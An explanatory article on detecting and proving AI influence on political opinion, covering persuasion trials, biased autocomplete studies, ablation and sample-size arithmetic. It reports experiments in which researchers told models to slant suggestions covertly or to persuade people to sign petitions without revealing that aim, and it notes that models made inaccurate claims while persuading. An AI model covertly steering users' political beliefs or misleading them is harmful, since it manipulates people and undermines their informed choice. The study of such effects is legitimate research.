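# Why AI influence on opinion is hard to detect and prove

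## What it takes to show that an AI system changed opinion

AI influence on opinion is the effect that AI systems have on what people believe about politics, public policy and other contested matters. Most of these systems are everyday products, such as chatbots that answer questions about parties and taxes, writing assistants that suggest the next words of a message, editing tools that rephrase social media posts, and ranking software that sets the order in which people see those posts. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed.

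Researchers have found many signs that AI systems shift opinion. Proof that a particular system changed a population's opinions is much rarer, and proof that the change came from a lasting feature of that system is rarer still. A sign is an observation that suggests influence but has other plausible explanations, such as a lopsided answer about abortion or a poll that moves in the month after a new assistant comes out. Proof requires evidence that rules out those explanations.

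Governments may have to act before they have proof that an AI system changed opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed. On manipulation, the report cites a range of laboratory studies in which interacting with AI systems measurably changed people's beliefs, but only limited evidence of how effective the systems are outside the laboratory. Courts face a similar choice under their own standards of proof.

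### Models, weights and instructions

Many of these products are built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. During training, an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. Developers first pre-train a model on text from across the internet, then refine it in post-training, where they reward some kinds of answer and penalise others. The company that runs the product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The finished system contains more than the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

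A slant in a chatbot's answers can come from the pre-training text, the rewards in post-training, a sentence in the system prompt, or a web page the system just fetched. Users can't tell which from the reply alone. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, examine them and train the model further. With a closed model, outsiders can do little more than send questions and read the replies, and developers often disclose little about the training data.

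### Four links from cause to opinion

Suppose that a chatbot's answers about a pension reform lean towards the reform, and that public support for the reform then rises. To show that the chatbot raised it, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. Something inside the system produces a slant, meaning a measured tendency of the output to favour one side of a contested question.
2. The slanted output reaches people, in numbers that the investigator can state.
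3. It changes what those people believe, compared with what they would have believed without it.
4. The changes add up across the population, and neither cancel out nor fade before they matter.

Showing that an AI system changed opinion takes several kinds of evidence, held by different people. A tester with a computer can measure whether the system's answers are slanted. Usage records show whether anyone asks about a topic such as pensions, but the company usually holds them. Showing that the answers change beliefs requires an experiment with human participants, and showing a change across a population requires a larger study.

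An experiment can show that an AI system changes opinions without showing that people would be exposed to it outside the experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argued about it in text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the cause of the slant was known. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI conversations had initially moved agreement by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The paper adds that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion, because digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it moves each of them. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median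 of 14 minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long, information-dense conversations were the most effective, but leaves open whether people would keep up such conversations outside a survey.

A change of opinion doesn't guarantee a change in behavior, so showing that AI changed votes requires measuring votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and the effects on signing were uncorrelated.

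Reports of AI influence often fail to separate these links. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) claims that AI intervention "consistently shifts human beliefs" towards the side that the AI agents advocate. The humans in the study were simulated by 200 software agents, which exchanged views with 80 AI agents over 50 rounds on subjects such as Brexit and abortion. The result therefore doesn't show whether real people would respond in the same way.

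*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) has much firmer evidence for the first link, which it measures directly. It finds a slant in the notes that Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, wrote to explain posts about abortion, and it ties that slant to particular guidelines in the model's instructions. It covers the fourth link, the effect on the population, only through a mathematical model of a social network, in which the long-run shift in average opinion reached up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. That result is a calculation of what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes, and the multiplier depends on how stubborn the modelled users are.

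For years hardly anyone tried to measure the later links. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies. They tested whether people could tell AI content from human content, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether the content affected their memory. The large persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 have since provided much evidence on the third link, but less on the second and fourth.

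### Incidental and structural influence

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and some of those answers will lean one way by chance. A loaded question or a faulty update that the company reverses the next day can also tilt a reply. Such influence is incidental, meaning that it comes from chance or a temporary fault and disappears on retesting. Structural influence comes from a stable feature of the system and pushes in the same direction across prompts, users and time. The distinction matters for the fourth link because accidental leans in opposite directions tend to cancel over millions of conversations, while a constant lean does not.

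The easiest thing to check is whether a result recurs. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against parliamentary motions, then reworded the prompt by reordering clauses, changing its assertiveness or swapping in synonyms. Smaller models sometimes flipped their votes, while two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, stayed highly stable. For all the models, the broad pattern of which parties they agreed with and where they fell on a map of ideologies stayed the same under every rewording. A single surprising vote from one of the smaller models would be an incidental result, while the pattern across many motions passes the first test of a structural one.

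Rewording the questions is only a mild test of whether a model's political lean is stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which a model's measured political position moved when testers gave it a persona, a described character to play, and in which multiple-choice and open-ended questions produced different results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) makes stability its first research question, examining how much the scores of two open-weight model families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on a popular political questionnaire depend on wording, language and answer format. A lean that appears only when a tester forces a choice between four options may never show up when a user asks for help with an essay. Evidence from IssueBench, a test built on realistic requests for writing help, therefore carries more weight. *Political Ideology Shifts* cites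 the IssueBench finding that biases persisted, though their direction and strength depended on the issue.

An audit, meaning a systematic test by someone other than the system's ordinary users, has to record the product version and the date, because a slant can be temporary. A company can add an instruction that pushes users steadily in one direction for two months and then remove it, and a test after the removal would find nothing. Finding no slant in November is therefore weak evidence that there was none in October. Versions and dates also help identify the cause. A slant that survives several versions points towards something they share, perhaps the training data or a standing company policy, while one that begins on the day of an update points to the update.

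The remaining tests concern the cause. An investigator must show that a suspected cause was present for as long as the slant was, and that removing it removes the slant. Researchers call the second step ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see which one produces the effect. Anyone who has the text of a system prompt can do this easily by deleting a sentence and asking the same questions again. Ablating training data can be close to impossible, because it means retraining the model without the suspect material, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers instead use a proxy model, an accessible model that they can train both with and without the material. This experiment can prove that the material is able to cause the slant, but researchers can only infer that it did so in the commercial product.

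Ablation can also miss a component that contributes to the slant. If the training data and the system prompt both push the same way, deleting the prompt may barely change the slant, and a hasty tester would conclude that the prompt had no effect.

### What would have happened anyway

A bakery puts up a new sign in the first week of December and sells more bread than it did in November. People buy more bread in December anyway, so to judge the sign's effect, the owner would have to compare December's sales with what the bakery would have sold that month without the new sign. Nobody can observe this counterfactual baseline, so the owner can only approximate it, for instance with the sales of a similar bakery nearby that kept its old sign.

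The baseline for a change in opinion is what people would have believed, or what a model would have said, without the suspected cause. Surveys in March and October of an election year might show support for a pension reform rising by four points. But between the surveys, the parties campaigned, a pension fund failed, newspapers changed their line, and the company behind the chatbot replaced its model twice. The surveys alone can't show how much each of these contributed to the rise. Comparing chatbot users with non-users also fails, because the two groups already differed in age, interest in politics and other ways before anyone used the chatbot.

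A randomised trial deals with both problems. It assigns people to conditions by chance, so news and campaigns affect each group equally and researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Researchers still have to choose a suitable comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which removes any effect of merely having a conversation. They also note that the comparison could instead be whatever AI persuasion displaces. Someone who asks a chatbot about pensions might otherwise have read a partisan leaflet, and even a slanted answer could leave that person less misled than the leaflet would have. The net effect on society may therefore be smaller than the shift measured against a neutral chat, or may go in the opposite direction.

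Researchers cannot always assign people at random, and taking a system away from people who already have it changes more than one thing in their day. Lai and colleagues distinguish controlled systems from sprawling ones. A hospital can record when doctors use AI and what happens to the patients, but no such record exists for a whole society. Their example is a family deciding whether to flee a disaster. Observers can count who left, but past evacuations have depended on whether people received the order, understood it and could afford to go. An analyst would have to account for all of these factors to credit the decision to a single piece of information.

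### The arithmetic of small effects

Even a clean trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Two conventions govern the calculation. At the 5% level, a trial of something useless will wrongly report an effect one time in twenty. With 80% power, a trial of something that does work will detect it four times in five. To satisfy both, the true difference between two group averages has to be about 2.8 times its own margin of statistical error (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). That error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, which leads to

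n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size, the difference between the groups in standard deviations of the outcome. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounds the 15.7 up to 16 to make a rule that one can do in the head.

Detecting a 3-point shift on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 (d = 0.1) takes about 1,570 people per group, which is within reach of a university team. But if only one person in ten uses the chatbot and the other nine are unaffected, the average shift drops to 0.3 points, d drops to 0.01, and each group needs about 157,000 people, a hundred times as many. The table applies the same formula, and the same assumed standard deviation of 30 points, to the shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues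 measured.

| Average shift in the group | d | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points, straight after a conversation with AI | 0.43 | 85 |
| 3 points, everyone exposed | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 1.9 points, what remained months later | 0.063 | 3,900 |
| 0.3 points (3 points, one person in ten exposed) | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.19 points (1.9 points, one person in ten exposed) | 0.0063 | 391,000 |

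Development economists know this problem well, because people often ignore the loans and courses they are offered. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, by the economist David McKenzie, gives the general rule: the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up between the two groups. A large difference is hard to create for AI, because once chatbots are widely used, the control group uses them too. A trial that raises use from 50% to 60% needs a sample 100 times as large as if everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group used the chatbot, just like a trial that raises use of a little-known product from 0% to 10%.

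In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, McKenzie shows that low take-up reduces a trial's power less than the inverse-square rule predicts if the people most responsive to a programme are also the most likely to join it. In his example, a trial with 99.7% power at full take-up has 64.7% at half take-up, or 90.4% if the half who join are the most responsive. At 5% take-up the power is very low either way, and he keeps the inverse-square rule as the cautious default. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot could be unusually persuadable or unusually settled in their views, so it is hard to know whether a trial of one would have more or less power than the rule predicts.

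Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by asking each person's opinion beforehand and adjusting for it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls from 157,000 to about 57,000. Another option is to recruit only users of the system, measure the shift among them, and multiply it by the share of the population that uses the system. This is usually the practical choice, but the result is a product of two estimates rather than a direct measurement of the population, and it leaves out any influence users have on their neighbours.

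A trial may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, gives the example of a tutoring programme that raised children's test scores by 0.28 standard deviations, which a smaller study could easily have missed. Most of the opinion shifts in the table are smaller than that.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, conclude that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult. Both are persuasive against a swing of several points, but a swing of a tenth of a point would have left the 2024 elections looking the same.

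A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can change the result of a close election. If ten million people vote and the result is 50.1% to 49.9%, the margin is 20,000 votes, so slightly more than 10,000 people changing sides would reverse it. If one voter in ten uses the AI system, that is about one user in a hundred. To detect a change of that size in how people vote, a standardized effect (d) of about 0.002, a trial would need about 3.9 million people in each group. The two groups together would include nearly eight in ten voters.

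## Biased writing suggestions that change opinions unnoticed

Autocomplete software predicts the rest of a sentence and displays it, usually in grey, for the writer to accept with the tab key. Many email programs and word processors now offer it. A slanted autocomplete tool could influence people while they put their own views into words, without appearing to argue with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 2,582 participants. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

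### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had developed the method three years earlier in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned each participant to write alone, with an assistant that favoured social media, or with one that opposed it. OpenAI's GPT-3 model generated the suggestions, and the researchers slanted them by adding hidden instructions to the model's input. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model followed the opinion of anyone who argued strongly for the other side. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it produced supported the intended view.

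Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. That doesn't prove a change of opinion, because people may accept a sentence they don't believe to save time. The researchers therefore later surveyed everyone on whether social media is good for society. Of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Detecting effects that small takes roughly 320 and 435 people per group, respectively, and each group had about 500.

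### The 2026 experiments

The 2023 study covered only one topic and did not measure opinions before the task. It also couldn't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading new arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues designed their experiments to fill these gaps.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardized tests in education, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Some participants wrote alone. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, which GPT-3.5 generated under instructions to favour the tests. Another group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. In a survey afterwards, opinions in the autocomplete group were nearly half a point closer to the AI's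 position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. The list had a weaker effect.

The other experiment measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote anything. Each was then randomly assigned one of four subjects: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the subject. People who saw them moved from their earlier views towards the assistant's, while the control group's views did not change. The suggestions read like ordinary arguments. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

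Half a point is an eighth of the full range of a five-point scale. That is about as large as the immediate shift from the AI conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, although the subjects and comparison groups differ.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the standardized testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told him that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". Because these participants chose to accept nothing, comparing them with the control group is not a randomised comparison. However, the most likely distortion would hide an effect rather than create one. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted nothing in 2026 probably contained a larger share of opponents of standardized tests than the control group. That makes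 it harder to attribute a shift in favour of the tests to self-selection.

### Why writers did not notice

About three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also said the assistant had not influenced their thinking.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the reason by interviewing 19 people immediately after they had written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memories. Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then find the words. With autocomplete, a finished sentence appeared when the writer paused for a second or two, and the writer switched to judging it. One participant, a trained writer, complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Most accepted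 a sentence if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict what they meant to say.

Participants felt in charge because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said that the assistant had not influenced them because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But participants could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". This kind of slant is hard to notice one sentence at a time, because every sentence can be true and reasonable while the selection favours one side.

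### Why warnings failed

In the experiment with four topics, the researchers told participants that the assistant was biased, some before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, because similar messages have had some success against misinformation. The experiment divided its participants among several conditions, so it could still have missed a small benefit.

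A warning about misinformation prompts people to check whether a claim is true. Someone who checks the sentence about the Eighth Amendment will find that lawyers do make that argument, so they will find nothing false to reject. A message that arrives after the task has a different weakness, because to correct for the influence, people would have to know what they would have thought without the suggestions. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might have to appear alongside each biased suggestion to have any effect, which these experiments did not test.

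A separate team, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), also tested warnings in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 669 people write opinion paragraphs and then edit an AI-generated version. Some first had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make their political opinion seem more extreme. The notices did not reliably change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. The experiment did not measure what writers believed afterwards, so it supports the other 2026 result only indirectly.

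### Complaints and self-reports

The 2023 data suggest that few users of a slanted writing tool would notice the slant and complain, so companies and regulators may not be able to rely on complaints to detect it. When the assistant contradicted participants' own views, 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% when it supported their views. The number of complaints would therefore depend on users' politics as well as on the tool, and the same tool would draw fewer in a town that shared its politics than in one that opposed them.

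Users' own accounts of whether the tool changed their minds are also unreliable. People who disagreed with the assistant were the most likely to notice its slant, but only about 20% of them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought about social media before it began. The assistants shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A survey that asks "Has your opinion changed since you began using this product?" would therefore miss some of the change, because people's memory of their original opinion shifts as well.

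### Do people take on the views they have written?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues propose that the assistant leads people to write in a more one-sided way, and that their opinions then follow their writing. Psychologists have several theories of why this might happen. Under cognitive dissonance theory, someone who had doubts about fracking but has just written three sentences in favour of it finds the mismatch uncomfortable, so they adjust their stated opinion to fit. Under self-perception theory, people with no settled view infer one from their own behaviour, so they conclude from their essay that they support fracking. Under a third theory, biased scanning, the arguments for fracking are freshest in the writer's mind when they answer the survey question.

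Comparing autocomplete with a fixed list of arguments is the best test of whether new information explains the whole effect. If it did, reading the list should have changed opinions as much as autocomplete did, but it changed them less. The 2023 data also suggest that new information is not the whole explanation. Participants' sentences differed between the groups from the first one onwards, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually.

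However, the comparison with the list leaves room for other explanations. Autocomplete showed people arguments one at a time, mid-sentence, for as long as they wrote, while the other group read the list before starting. The autocomplete group may have moved further because it paid closer attention to the arguments, regardless of what it wrote. A better test would randomly assign some people to type out the suggestions and others only to watch them appear.

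The simplest theory, that people come to believe the sentences they accept, doesn't explain the results for participants who accepted nothing. Bhat and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Some of their interviewees rejected a suggestion and then wrote about the same idea in their own words, or wrote a rebuttal that kept to the assistant's subject. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about worldwide connections. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even excluding text they had accepted directly. Part of this correlation must arise because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun, but the difference between the randomly assigned groups shows that the assistants changed what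 people wrote about. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a specific mechanism.

### Guessing the purpose, paid participants and duration

Participants sometimes guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study's purpose was, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. To produce the whole shift of 0.22 standard deviations, those people would each have had to move by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is implausible. The 2026 experiments hid the key question among unrelated topics. The failed warnings are also evidence against a demand effect, because a participant who knew that the assistant was biased and wanted to please the researchers would more likely have resisted it than followed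 it. However, people who had just argued for one side may still have chosen a matching answer to be consistent.

The 2023 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly, and the fastest writers showed the largest shift in what they wrote. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote differently from the control group, and participants overall composed 63% of their sentences without any help. Convenience therefore explains only part of the effect on the writing. It is less clear whether the results carry over to people who write because they care about the subject. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people have entrenched views about it. The later results on the death penalty and fracking suggest that the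 effect is not limited to such topics, but those participants were also writing on an assigned subject.

The largest gap in the evidence is how long the shift lasts. The 2026 researchers measured opinions weeks before the task, which gave them a good baseline, but they did not measure them again weeks afterward. The 2023 researchers described the shift as "likely transient" when they discussed the risk to participants. If a half-point shift from autocomplete faded as fast as the shift from Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations, less than a tenth of a point would remain after several months. An experiment with a single writing task can't show whether daily use would renew the effect before it faded or whether people would get used to the suggestions and stop responding.

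### From a planted bias to a product on sale

These experiments are strong evidence that slanted output can change people's beliefs. They don't show whether any commercial writing tool is slanted, because the researchers added the bias themselves. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania", but to show that autocomplete could sway that many, someone would first have to find a product that consistently favours one candidate.

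Jakesch and colleagues explain why their 2023 experiment could overstate or understate the influence of real products. They deliberately made the model strongly opinionated, and expected most deployed models to have weaker and less consistent opinions. But their participants used the assistant once, while customers use one every day, and millions of people may share the same model and read what others write with it. If a real product had a tenth of the effect they found, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it.

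Röttger and colleagues' main study came closer to everyday use, because it used Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without any planted opinion. The 1,501 writers, all in the United Kingdom, edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which version they were reading judged the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, which most writers said they did not want. But writers on both sides can seem more extreme at once, so this is not evidence that the AI pushed them towards one side. The study also measured what readers thought of the writers, so it does not show whether the writers' own opinions changed.

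## Chatbots and voters, from persuasion trials to the 2026 US midterms

A writing assistant influences people as they write. A chatbot can influence them more openly by arguing for a candidate or policy. It can also give voters wrong information. Researchers have tested chatbots' arguments in large randomised trials. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, several organisations tested how accurately popular chatbots answered voters' questions.

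### Trials on candidates and policies

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* simultaneously published two sets of persuasion trials. The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants had a short conversation with an AI that argued for a candidate. In all three countries, potential voters moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris, so news that favoured one candidate can't explain both shifts.

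Voters can move towards a candidate without switching to them. If a Harris voter's rating of Trump rises from 10 to 14 out of 100, that counts as an effect in the trial, but the person will almost certainly still vote for Harris.

The chatbots were also unevenly inaccurate. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge, even when the models are instructed to stay truthful. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to stay truthful and get chatbots that differ in accuracy.

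The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, dealt with policies. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

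The researchers also randomly varied the strategy in the model's instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. However, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

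The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The researchers believe the two versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training. A company can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive by updating it without changing its name, and a trial of the earlier version would understate the effect of the later one.

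Other researchers have found less benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages on controversial US issues with tailored messages and interactive ones. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. In the *Science* trials, by contrast, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, but the difference was only 2.9 points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

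### AI against trained persuaders

A 9-point shift is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary paid volunteers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

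The table gives the shift that each group produced compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

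The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply in the time available.

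The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded by the follow-up survey. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers. They had not preregistered the follow-up, and about seven in ten of the participants in the policy experiments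 answered it. A conversation in the final week before an election has much less time to fade than one in January, which may leave little trace by November.

### From a paid conversation to a vote

Participants in both UK studies were paid volunteers from the research site Prolific. The researchers excluded people who failed a check of their writing or engagement. The results therefore describe people who are willing to read and type about politics for several minutes.

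Some trials also require people to stay with the message, which researchers call forced exposure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants talked to one of four commercial models about immigration or the minimum wage, or were assigned to a placebo group that saw nothing political. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas a voter outside a survey can close the window after one sentence. The *Science* trials were less strict. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven rounds and nine minutes. Many people seem willing to continue such a conversation once it has started, but the trials can't measure how many would start one.

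The trials also differ from everyday use because the models are instructed to persuade. In the trials behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the system prompt instructed the model to get the participant to sign a petition without revealing that aim. A voter who asks an ordinary chatbot about a candidate is usually talking to a system with no such instruction. The trials are therefore better evidence of what a campaign or a dishonest operator could do than of what standard chatbots do.

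Participants also heard from only one side, whereas a voter during a campaign may talk to one party's chatbot and then see the other party's advertisements or talk to its chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move people in either direction, so the effects of two equally good campaign chatbots might largely cancel out. They would not cancel out if one campaign had a better model, or if the company supplying both campaigns decided which positions its model would argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities.

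Reach may limit chatbots' effect on voters more than anything else. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 2% of them have a conversation as long as those in the trials. Even if each of those 20,000 people moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across the million would be about a quarter of a point, and some of that would be among people who already supported the candidate.

The techniques that best change opinions may not be the best at changing behaviour. In the petition trials, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Making a small donation to a children's charity is also very different from voting for a different party.

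### The sceptical case and the replies to it

Simon and Altay give the fullest argument that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. They argue that AI content has to reach people before it can influence them, and that voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. False stories were cheap to produce before AI, and the people who consume most of them seek them out. More or better content should therefore make little difference unless it fills an unmet demand.

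Simon and Altay also draw on decades of research on campaigns. Kalla and Broockman analyzed 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. If more than $15 billion of spending in the 2024 US election cycle bought such small changes, Simon and Altay see little reason to expect a new way of producing messages to transform elections.

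In their paper, they accept that conversations with AI can change minds, but they object that the evidence comes from people researchers paid to talk to a chatbot, while real voters can avoid one they distrust, just as conspiracy theorists avoid Wikipedia. A survey they cite found that only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics.

The strongest counterevidence comes from the persuasion trials. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told Scientific American that the findings go against the prevailing belief that political opinions are extremely hard to change. Unlike an advertisement, a conversation can answer a voter's particular objection. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite field experiments in which long conversations with human canvassers durably changed political attitudes, so conversation can be persuasive outside paid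 surveys too. But Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero comes from real campaigns, while the chatbot effects come from surveys, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

Another reply is that many more people now use chatbots for political information. About 40% of the Americans who answered a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship had looked up election information with AI tools, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The survey behind the 7% figure asked a different question, so the two numbers don't measure a trend. Still, Simon and Altay treat getting people's attention as the main obstacle, and people who consult a chatbot have chosen to give it theirs. Others see AI answers without looking for them. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which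 studies extremism and disinformation, showing that about 60% of Americans read the AI summaries in search results. Campaigns also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so they don't have to wait for voters to come to them.

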